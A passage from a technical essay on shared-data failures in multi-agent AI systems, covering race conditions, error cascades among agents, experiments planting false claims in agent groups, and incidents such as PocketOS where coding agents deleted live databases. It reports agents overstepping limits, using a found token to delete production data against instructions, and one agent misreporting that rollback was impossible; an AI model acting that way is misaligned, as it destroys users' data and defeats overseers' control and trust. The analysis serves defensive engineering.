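| Source | A delayed Enactor applied an old plan, and another Enactor's clean-up deleted it | A permission change made a query return duplicate rows |
| Missing check | Whether the plan was still the newest when applied, and unused when deleted | Whether the file was usable before it went out |
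| Distribution | Every program looked up the same regional name | Every machine received its own copy of the file |
| Detection | Hundreds of alarms, with DNS identified after 50 minutes | A failed test within minutes, with the file identified after about two hours |
| Repair | Engineers restored the records by hand after 2 hours 37 minutes | Engineers sent out an older file by hand after about 3 hours |

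Amazon's fault needed the delayed write and the clean-up to happen to overlap. Either one alone would probably have done little harm. Cloudflare's fault did not depend on timing, since every new file was bad once the permission change had reached all the database servers. A realistic test of the query after the change would probably have exposed it, while Amazon's fault could have stayed hidden through years of testing.

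Amazon had one shared record, whereas Cloudflare had a separate copy of its file on every machine. Cloudflare's copies all came from the same query, so they gave no more protection than a single file would have. Google's outage in June 2025 also began with bad data that spread to many regions.

Engineers at both companies soon knew that something had failed, but they still had to work out which write was responsible. That search took up much of Cloudflare's outage. A system that linked each failure to the latest changes in the data behind it could have shortened the search.

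### What carries over to AI agents

The gap between checking and acting is likely to be a bigger problem for agents, because the model has to read one result and choose its next step before it acts. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 agent tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems. In 56 of them, something the agent read in one step could change before a later step relied on it. In the messaging tasks, the average gap between two such steps was 1.7 seconds. Combining the steps into one tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

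Their other defences helped less. Rewriting the user's instructions reduced the number of plans with the flaw from 55 to 53, and an automatic monitor found at most a quarter of the risky sequences. With all three defences together, the share of runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. These figures count opportunities for an error rather than actual wrong writes, and they come from one older model, GPT-4o. There is little other research to compare them with, as the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on the problem. The second reports the same flaw in ten open-source agents that use web browsers, where a page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

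At the parts supplier, for example, the support agent might check that an order has not left the warehouse, write a reply to the customer, and then cancel the order. If the stock agent dispatches the goods while the support agent is writing the reply, the database will show a cancelled order for goods that are on a lorry. *CoAgent* (2026) describes cases like this, in which the fault lies in the order of the agents' reads and writes, not in their reasoning. *Position* (2026) gives an example even closer to Amazon's, in which one agent reads a plan, a second agent corrects it, and the first carries on with the old version.

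Cloudflare's lesson about internal files applies directly to agents. A record that one agent writes for another should get the same checks as data from outside the company, even though it comes from inside and looks trustworthy.

The remedies apply less well to AI agents. Amazon could model its Enactors because they always follow the same few steps, but an agent may take a different path each time, and Lilienthal and Hong point out that the traditional defences assume fixed code. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) adds that database theory usually assumes the data a program has read stays locked or frozen until the program finishes, an assumption that is often untrue while a model is generating its answer.

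Simple comparisons could also have caught the faults at both companies. A program can compare two plan numbers or count the features in a file without knowing anything about load balancers or bots. But a similar check can't reveal that 40 bearings should be 480. The two outages are therefore strong evidence of how far a bad write can spread, but we can learn little from them about how often agents will make one or how to recognise it.

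Agents can also choose actions that nobody programmed. In December 2025, a much smaller interruption hit an AWS service that shows customers their costs. In *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, Jacobs cites unnamed employees who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes without human intervention, that it chose to delete and recreate the service's environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access, which it said could cause the same problem with any tool or manual action, and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Amazon is right that any tool can have too much access, but a conventional program like the Enactor would have kept to the steps in its code, even if its login allowed more.

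## How agents pass on each other's errors through shared data

An agent can also do damage while following its instructions, because it acts on what other agents have written. At the parts supplier, the stock agent has recorded a delivery of 480 bearings as 40, and the other four agents are about to use that figure.

Suppose the stock agent was unsure about the 40. Before making its tool call, it may have written something like "unit unclear, assuming single bearings". The stock table has columns only for the product, quantity and date, so the 40 goes into the database and the remark stays in the agent's own log. To the next agent, the 40 looks the same as a figure someone got by counting the shelf.

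### Five agents that follow their rules

If the shelf was empty before the delivery, the database now shows 40 bearings in stock, while the warehouse holds 480. The company has told its purchasing agent to reorder in lots of 40 cartons (480 bearings) when stock is below 100 bearings.

| Agent | What it reads | Its rule | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | A delivery note with quantity 40 | Record the quantity on the note | A receipt of 40 bearings |
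| Purchasing | 40 in stock | Reorder below 100 | An order for 40 cartons |
| Sales | 40 in stock and a request for 200 | Never promise more than the stock | A refused order |
| Billing | 40 on the order, the receipt and the invoice | Pay when all three agree | A payment in full |
| Support | The stock figure and the refused order | Explain decisions from the records | A note that the bearing is scarce |

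None of these agents broke a rule. The stock agent's rule was incomplete because it didn't include checking the unit, and the other four rules work well as long as the stock figure is right.

Each agent also left a new record. If a manager doubts the 40 and looks for confirmation, she will find a paid invoice for 40, a refused order and a note about a shortage. The refusal and the note both come from the wrong figure, and the invoice matches only because it counts cartons. But the three records look like separate pieces of evidence, and an agent that searched the database for support could also easily conclude from them that the 40 is right.

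The purchasing agent's order then arrives, and the stock agent makes the same mistake again. If we ignore sales for the moment, the figures develop like this:

| Delivery | Recorded stock | Actual stock | Purchasing agent's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 480 | Orders 40 cartons |
| Second | 80 | 960 | Orders 40 cartons |
| Third | 120 | 1,440 | Stops ordering |

The company now has three times as many bearings as it needed, and the sales agent still turns away anyone who wants more than 120.

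The pause in ordering is also temporary. Each sale lowers both figures by one, so after 21 sales the recorded stock is 99 and the purchasing agent orders again. From then on it places one order for every 40 bearings sold, and each order brings in 480, so the company buys 12 bearings for each one it sells. In the database this looks like a popular product, with frequent orders and stock that is always low.

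### Cascades as a recognised risk

Errors that pass from agent to agent form a cascade, in which one fault spreads as each component acts on the faulty output of another. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, included cascading failures in its top 10 for AI agents, published in December 2025. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal's public draft of that entry, describes a chain reaction that starts from a single compromised or malfunctioning agent. According to SC Media, OWASP's published account defines the risk as an initial defect being amplified until it affects the whole system, and lists rapid spread among the symptoms.

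The definition covers accidents as well as attacks. *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, explains that the category depends on how a fault spreads, not on whether it began with a model's mistake, a bad reply from a tool or a poisoned memory entry. An attacker who can write to a shared store can plant a false record, and other agents may then treat it like any other record. The effect on the supplier would be the same as if the wrong number had been an accident.

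The supplier's agents fit this definition. A few experiments have tried to measure how often a wrong claim spreads in practice.

### Planting one false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026) planted a single false claim in groups of AI agents and counted how many came to rely on it. They used six popular frameworks (software kits for connecting agents) in three layouts. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a manager hands out tasks and collects the results. In a mesh, every agent reads the whole conversation.

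The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice in the first agent's standing instructions, claiming that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the agent mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% had. Several groups included an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

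These figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary mistake, because a language model is trained to follow its standing instructions. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and measured how often it ended up in the group's final output. The rate was close to zero in most settings, although it reached 46.7% for one framework on multi-step maths problems. When they presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security matter, the rate rose to between 77% and 100% in five of the six frameworks, and was between about 30% and 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

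The agents could often resist a false claim, but much less often when it seemed to come from an authority. A shared database that serves as the system of record already has that authority, so agents are less likely to resist a wrong stock figure in it, even without any special wording.

How far the claim spread also depended on which agent received it first. In the two star frameworks, a claim planted with the manager reached all the agents, while one planted with a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Workers got most of their information through the manager, so it acted as a filter. The supplier's stock agent has a worker's job, but it writes to a table that all the other agents read directly, so its mistakes may spread more like a manager's.

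### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues also describe the process with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let p be the probability that an agent currently accepts the false claim, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the same probability for each agent whose output it reads. After one round of messages, its probability becomes

(1 − δ)p + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − βq₁)(1 − βq₂)…].

Here β is the chance that one agent passes the claim to another in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for a mesh, so an agent that reads the output of one agent holding the claim has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in that round. If it reads the output of four such agents, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%.

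The model treats those four exposures as four separate chances to be persuaded, even if all four agents got the claim from the same place. The supplier's database could have the same effect, because the refused order and the shortage note in it repeat the original error in different forms.

A rare claim tends to grow if βρ is greater than δ. Here β is the rate at which an agent passes the claim to any one colleague, δ is the rate at which an agent drops it, and ρ measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. In a mesh of n agents, ρ equals n − 1, so for five agents the condition is 4β > δ. A claim could therefore spread even if an agent were three times as likely to drop it in a given round as to pass it to a given colleague. With the estimated values, 4β is 1.48 and δ is 0.025, so the claim spreads easily.

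The condition is less accurate for a one-way chain. No message comes back, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts that the claim will die out. But in the experiment, 92% of the agents in the chain were affected by the end, because the claim only had to travel down the line once. Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic rather than a calibrated prediction, which seems right.

The model's close fit to the data is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the fit has two adjustable numbers and only four data points for each layout. For this part, the researchers tracked a random codeword instead of a false claim. An agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, so the estimates show how readily agents copy text but may be a poor measure of how readily they believe it.

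The main experiments also have limits. The groups had three or four agents, the tasks were data analysis, maths problems and school science questions, and the paper doesn't name the language model behind the agents. Most importantly, the agents passed the claim on in messages rather than through rows in a database.

### Tests of a live shared memory

Some companies now sell storage designed for groups of agents. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested one such service, MemClaw, in May 2026. They built MemClaw themselves, so this is not an independent audit, although they report several unflattering results. They identify four ways in which shared memory can fail:

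- **Unauthorised leakage:** an agent retrieves a record that it has no right to see, such as a support agent reading notes meant for finance.
- **Stale propagation:** one agent updates a customer's address and another keeps using the old one.
- **Contradiction persistence:** two records that cannot both be true remain available, and an agent that reads both has no principled way to choose.
- **Provenance collapse:** nobody can trace a record to the agent or system that wrote it.

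The bearings error was not one of these four problems. The agents that received the figure of 40 were entitled to see it, it was the latest value, it didn't contradict any other stock figure, and it was clear that the stock agent had written it. A service could therefore pass a test for all four problems and still supply the wrong number.

Two of the four tests, provenance and propagation, went well. In the provenance test, the researchers wrote 50 chains of four records, each derived from the one before, and could trace every chain back to its start with the right writer at each step. In the propagation test, one agent wrote a fact and others in its group searched for it. They found it in 117 of 120 cases, and a new fact typically became visible in 0.83 seconds. Customers want this from shared memory, but it also lets other agents read a wrong fact within about a second.

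Access control was less reliable. An agent with low clearance could fetch another group's record if it had the record's identifier, because the software checked only which customer the record belonged to. The team fixed this during the study, and the service then blocked all 36 attempts in a repeat test.

The result on contradictions matters most for correcting errors. The researchers wrote two conflicting versions of each of 100 facts, once in sequence and once simultaneously, for a total of 200 pairs. In the 90 pairs where the service accepted both versions, it always marked the older one as outdated. But a separate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes as duplicates before the contradiction detector could examine them.

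Contradictory statements often have almost identical wording. If the supplier used a service like this, the filter might treat a correction from "received 40 bearings" to "received 480 bearings" as a repeat of the first entry and reject it, leaving the error in place. Some of the rejections in the test occurred because the test sentences were too alike, and Margalit and colleagues could not separate the two causes. They suggest checking for contradictions before removing duplicates.

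Even when the detector caught a conflict, it always chose the newer record. That is sensible if the facts have changed, but wrong if a careless agent has overwritten a correct figure. The tests did not check whether stored facts were true.

### What a large collection of failures adds

The largest study of how groups of agents fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,642 traces, each the complete log of one run, from seven frameworks working mostly on coding, maths and general assistant tasks. Six experts first read about 150 traces closely and listed 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then used the list to label all the traces, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

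The 14 kinds fall into three groups. Problems in the system's design, such as agents that repeat steps or do not recognise when to stop, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3%, and poor checking of the work for 23.5%.

One of their examples resembles the bearings case. A supervisor agent told a second agent to use an email address to log in to a phone app. The second agent could see from the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor did not ask for more detail, and the logins kept failing. As with the delivery note, one agent had information that would have explained the problem but did not pass it on.

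The percentages show how common each kind of failure was, not how far errors spread between agents. They also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the mix of failures may be different in newer ones.

Newer work supports the broad categories more than the exact shares. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares the list with three of its own case studies, in which agents estimated probabilities. In one, the later agents in a chain settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had any real evidence, which fits the category of poor checking. A second case, in which the group talked a correct minority out of its view, also fits. The third, in which agents drifted towards a midpoint, has no clear place on the list.

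Language models can disagree about why a run failed, which is another reason to doubt the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, found that failed runs often finish without any error message, so someone has to work out the cause afterwards. When several language models did this for the same runs, they gave different causes. Cemri and colleagues did check their labelling model against human experts, but another model might have produced somewhat different percentages. Better data is hard to find. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) describes labelled failures with a known root cause as extremely scarce.

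*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) proposes a new list of failures that covers only communication between agents. It draws the list from discussions that ended in a wrong answer. This sample is good for studying how errors develop, but it excludes discussions in which an agent caught the mistake and the group succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents correct each other.

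### When another agent catches the error

Agents sometimes stop an error. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, most false claims that were stated plainly never reached the final output, and a manager agent often kept a worker agent's mistake from spreading. An agent seems more likely to object to a claim when it has conflicting information and no strong reason to defer.

A small change would give the supplier's billing agent that kind of information. If the purchasing agent recorded its orders in single bearings, the billing agent would see an order for 480 and a receipt for 40. It pays only when the figures agree, so it would hold the payment and ask someone to check. All the documents now show 40, which hides the difference in units.

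An agent that notices a conflict also needs to be able to act on it. Xie and colleagues built a filter that broke each message into separate claims, compared them with confirmed facts and blocked the false ones. With the filter, the false claim was absent from the final output in 89% to 94% of runs. When they kept the checks but removed the blocking, this fell to 3.1%, close to the 2.2% with no protection. Likewise, an agent that comments on a suspicious figure may achieve little if other agents can still read and use the figure.

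Asking an agent to review its own message before sending it helped much less than the filter, with about 32% of runs ending clean. But the filter used a reference collection of facts the researchers had prepared. A company would rarely have one for its daily deliveries, because its reference is supposed to be the same database the agents are changing.

Errors also take more work to correct as time passes. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step of a project. By then the agents had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing the error, respectively. A later intervention has more to clean up because the agents have done more work, so the increase doesn't show that they became more resistant to correction. In the supplier's case, correcting the error after the first delivery means fixing one receipt and a few records that depend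 on it. After the third delivery, the supplier also has 960 bearings that it may not be able to return.

### From the laboratory to a company's database

The risk to the company depends on how often agents make errors as well as how far those errors spread. The experiments used planted errors, so even a 100% adoption rate in the laboratory doesn't show how often agents make them. If the supplier's stock agent misread one delivery note in a thousand and handled 50 a day, it would make a new mistake about every 20 days.

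Errors are probably more dangerous in a database than in a conversation. A laboratory experiment with conversing agents ends after a few rounds, but a wrong row can stay in a database for months and mislead agents created later. A message may also express doubt or contain a strange phrase that makes the next agent suspicious, whereas a quantity column contains only a number.

Other differences help the company catch errors. Business software often follows fixed procedures that expose mismatches, and customers complain. People also still work alongside the agents. Unlike the agents, warehouse workers see the shelves, and one who has to find room for 1,440 bearings will eventually ask why the database shows 120.

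None of these studies put a wrong row into a company's working database and followed the company's agents for weeks. The MemClaw study came closest. It used a live service, but it used test facts written for the study and did not ask agents to run a business with them. The laboratory results therefore give good reason to expect that agents will act on one another's errors, but much less reason to trust any particular percentage for a deployed system.

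## When one login can delete the data and the backups

The wrong receipt at the parts supplier caused damage over weeks, one order at a time. An agent could do harm much faster with the login used for that receipt. If the login has permission to delete tables, the agent can remove the whole stock table with one command. If the login also works on the storage that holds the backups, the agent can delete those with a second command.

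A credential is whatever a program presents to show that it may act, such as a password or an API token. Its blast radius is everything that someone could damage by misusing it. In a fault tree for permanent data loss, a deletion and a failed backup must both occur if the login reaches only the database, but a single misuse is enough if the login also reaches the backups.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

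PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud platform. Most of the details come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. He describes this sequence:

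1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes before they go live.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request with the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume. Railway ran the command without asking for confirmation.
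5. The volume held the live database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so PocketOS lost access to them too.

The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup that PocketOS could still use was three months old.

Crane says he did not know that a token for managing domains could delete a database. He says Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created the token, and that customers could not limit a token to certain operations, environments or resources. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes part of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that customers could restrict a project token to one environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced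 a token with more access than the work required.

Both accounts can be largely right. Most of the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A token restricted to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's database.

Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and it described `volumeDelete` as permanent. But customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked for it back. An employee replied that the 48-hour window did not apply to deletions through the API. Railway's staff therefore seem to have known about the gap, but a customer who had only used the website could easily have assumed that every deletion was reversible.

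### What PocketOS got back

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Crane's post, which LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026) reproduces with the date 25 April, says the deletion happened the previous afternoon. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* (2026) gives 25 April instead.

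The reports also disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months, which matches the situation on Saturday. Τα Νέα's *Αδιανόητο* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data from internal disaster backups within an hour on Sunday evening. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery, which mentions no gaps. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. The later reports are more reliable on this point, so PocketOS probably recovered everything after about two days.

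Railway makes these disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up backups, and stores them at another site in case of events such as hardware failures. They survived because the token did not give access to them. PocketOS was lucky they existed and could not have planned on them. Customers had no access to them either, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

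### Who was responsible

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that one of its employees admitted in December 2025 to a serious bug in a mode meant to stop the agent from changing anything without approval. Cooper described the cause as a customer's rogue AI with a full-access token, according to Τα Νέα, and said the AI had used an old part of the API that lacked delayed deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

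Other developers blamed PocketOS. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, one user wrote that customers should be fine if they don't leave the key to their live system in a random file. This criticism is partly fair, because PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. But someone who stores a token for changing domains doesn't expect it to delete databases, and Railway changed its API within days, which suggests that the design was part of the problem.

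Railway confirms the request, the token's broad access and the recovery. The staging task and the credential mismatch rest mainly on Crane's account. The agent's reasons come from its own explanation, which Crane calls a confession, where it says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism warns that Crane relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model can produce a convincing but inaccurate explanation for an action, so the text is weak evidence of why the agent sent the command.

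### Similar deletions

Alexey Grigorev lost the database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, on 26 February 2026. He described the loss in March in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file.

Grigorev wanted to host a second website. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His new computer lacked the state file, which records the infrastructure Terraform manages, so Terraform began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer, and the agent unpacked it and switched to the old state file, which listed the live platform. It then ran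 `terraform destroy`, which deleted the database, its automatic snapshots and the platform's servers.

AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake left a file missing, which by itself only produced duplicates. The loss also required the old state file and a login that could delete the live platform.

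Crane compared his case with an earlier one at Replit, a company that sells a coding agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It also told him he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones.

The two explanations for Amazon's Kiro outage in December 2025 are compatible: the AI agent chose to delete an environment, and Amazon had misconfigured access. A fault tree would put them under an AND gate, because the deletion required both the agent's attempt and permissions that allowed it. Amazon can correct its permissions more reliably than it can predict every choice an agent makes.

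In July 2026 an AI agent running Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a personal web project. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of a schema. Prisma needs a scratch database for this and empties it first, but the agent gave it the live database's address. The reset affected all 22 tables. The developer restored much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

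| Case | Credential | What it reached | Missing check | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's built-in access | The live database | Separation of development and live data | The data, through a rollback |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Misconfigured access, according to Amazon | The environment of a cost-reporting service | Peer review of access to live systems | The service returned after 13 hours, with no reported data loss |
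| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Grigorev's AWS access | The database, its snapshots and the servers | Deletion protection, and a review of what the command would delete | A snapshot that only AWS could see |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An account-wide token meant for domains | The live volume and its backups | A limit on the token, and a delay on API deletions | Railway's disaster backups and a three-month-old copy |
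| Personal project, July 2026 | A direct connection to the live database | All 22 tables | A separate test database with its own login | Part of the data, in backups and other sources |

### Reports from August to October 2026

Two later cases involved files rather than databases. In August, the developer Sebastien Guillemot was building a script to clean up after his AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory. The check correctly marked the directory as dangerous, but the test's clean-up step reused the same variable name. Because the agent ran the test with permission to delete the home directory, the clean-up step deleted it. Guillemot recovered most of his data.

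In September, a developer asked Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed back to the live files. The agent followed the links while clearing the folder and deleted 48,218 live files. It also deleted the stored history that could have restored them, and the developer had no other copy.

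The largest reported loss is also the most doubtful. In October the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports that anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent deleted the episodes. TV4 first spoke only of a technical breakdown. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the channel later attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff and not to AI.

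TV4's statement leaves some doubt, because giving an agent too much access is also a human factor. But the channel explicitly denied that an autonomous agent was involved, so the case should not count as a confirmed agent deletion. Both sides agree that the edit is gone. TV4 says Mastiff's backup failed but the raw footage survived.

### Why a written instruction is not an access control

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. Crane also says that Cursor's standing instructions forbade destructive actions that the user had not requested. The rule the agent later quoted refers to destructive "git commands", which change the history of a code project. Taken literally, it did not cover deleting a volume through Railway's API. A stricter rule might have helped, but the agent would still have been able to break it.

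An instruction is part of the text a language model reads before it chooses its next action. It makes some actions less likely but does not prevent them. Railway's server received a request and a token, but not PocketOS's instructions. It checked that the token was valid for the request and ran the command. An access control works during that check on the server, and refuses any request the credential does not allow, whatever the agent has read or concluded. Crane likewise calls system prompts advisory and asks for enforcement in the API and the token system.

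A filter that blocks dangerous commands is stronger than an instruction because a separate program enforces it, but somebody has to anticipate each dangerous command. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with `curl`, a common program for sending web requests. The Prisma command in the July case was `migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison. A filter that looked only for words such as "drop" would have missed both. Grigorev argues in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

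Instructions are still worth writing because they can reduce how often an agent tries to delete data, but a company can't rely on them to prevent deletion.

### Narrower credentials

The principle of least privilege is that each login should have only the permissions its work requires. At the parts supplier, the stock agent's login could add receipts and read the product table, while the support agent's login could read orders and add notes. Neither agent needs permission to delete a table or access the backups. These limits would not affect the receipt for 40 bearings, because adding receipts is the stock agent's job, but they would stop that agent from deleting the whole table.

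A narrow login helps only if the agent cannot find a broader one. If R(c) stands for everything that credential c can damage, an agent that can read credentials c₁, c₂ and c₃ has a blast radius of

R(c₁) ∪ R(c₂) ∪ R(c₃),

which includes anything that at least one of them reaches. The login that PocketOS had given its agent for the task therefore mattered less than the most powerful token on the same machine. Narrow permissions can even make this situation more common, because an agent meets more refusals and may look for a way round them. A company that introduces narrower logins also needs to remove old tokens from the files and computers its agents can use.

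Short-lived credentials make forgotten tokens less dangerous. If a token expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in a file the next day cannot use it. According to Abdelwahab, users of Railway's tool server for agents log in through a browser, choose which projects the agent may reach, and grant it a short-lived token that isn't stored on disk. Expiry doesn't limit what an agent does while the token is valid, though, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

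Abdelwahab also claims that an agent cannot go rogue on this server because it can use only a fixed set of tools. That is true only if the agent has no other access. Cursor could run commands on the developer's computer, so it could have bypassed such a server with an old token it found there.

Thieves can use forgotten tokens too. In October 2026 Railway reported an intrusion, unrelated to any deletion of data by an AI agent, that may have exposed stored settings in up to 100,000 workspaces. The intruder was probably looking for AI service credentials and Railway API keys, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026). Short lifetimes and narrow permissions reduce the damage whether a token is stolen or misused by an agent.

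Separate logins for each environment address the mistake that the PocketOS agent described. If the agent could use only a staging login, the server would reject a request to delete the live volume, whatever the agent had guessed. But LatestLY reports that staging and live data shared the volume. If so, separate logins would not have been enough, because deleting the staging volume would also have deleted the live data. The environments also need separate storage, which costs more. Sharing seemed sensible to Grigorev when it saved a few dollars a month, but he is now considering separate AWS accounts for development and production.

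### Making deletion slower

Deletion protection is a setting that must be turned off before a resource can be deleted. Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and AWS after losing his database, but he acknowledges that anyone with the right access can still disable it from the command line. It stops an accidental `terraform destroy`, but an agent trying to finish a clean-up could disable the protection and run the command again. To prevent this, the login that deletes resources should not be able to change the setting.

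With delayed deletion, the system accepts the request but keeps the data for a while. In Railway's version, which Abdelwahab had described before the incident, the software calculates a deletion time, marks the volume and waits. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS case and now delays the deletion of backups too. A delay works even when nobody is watching, whereas an agent can answer its own confirmation prompt. Someone must still notice the loss within 48 hours. Crane noticed almost immediately, but a company that deletes an archive it opens once a month might not notice in time.

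The delay can also confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a forum thread from August 2026, a Railway customer kept repeating the delete command because the deleted volumes were still listed. Railway explained that the deletions had worked and that it had emailed a link for cancelling them. An agent could easily misread the same list, so the service should return a clear status such as "scheduled for deletion".

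Railway's delay applies to deleting volumes, but not to deleting the tables and rows inside them. The Prisma reset in July emptied a database without deleting the storage beneath it, so a delay on volume deletion would not have stopped it. To protect against that kind of loss, a company needs narrow database permissions, a second party's approval for destructive commands, and a backup that the agent's login cannot reach.

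### How often agents delete data

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases, because nobody counts the runs that cause no damage. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million agent runs, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion, but both totals are hypothetical. Cyera sells security products for data and AI, which gives it a reason to find and promote such cases.

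Incident collections can understate or overstate how often agents delete data. They miss deletions that companies keep private or repair quietly, while a dramatic case like PocketOS attracts dozens of articles. Reported incidents might increase from one year to the next because agents have become less careful, because more people use them, or because journalists have started looking.

Individual entries can also go out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The data loss claim describes the situation before Railway helped to recover the data, which AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page records. The 30 hours seem to be the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. Anyone who adds up losses from such collections should therefore check each case again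 after a few weeks.

The collections are more useful for learning how deletions happen. A company can start from a case such as PocketOS, search its own machines for tokens that its agents could read, and use a disposable copy of the system to test what each token can delete.

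## What makes a check independent

Narrower logins and delayed deletion would not have stopped the parts supplier's receipt for 40 bearings. To catch that error, a person or program has to look at the figure itself and find a reason to reject it.

A check is independent if its errors don't depend on the errors of the agent that wrote the record. Few checks are completely independent or completely dependent, so it is more useful to ask what a check has in common with that agent.

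### Five things a check can share with the writer

- Evidence is what the check looks at. If it sees only the row the agent wrote, it can't discover that the agent misread the delivery note.
- The method or model is how the check reaches its answer. Two copies of one language model may stumble over the same layout, while a short program that multiplies two columns will fail in other places.
- The specification is the statement of what counts as correct. If the company tells its agents to record the quantity on the note, a checker with the same instruction will approve 40.
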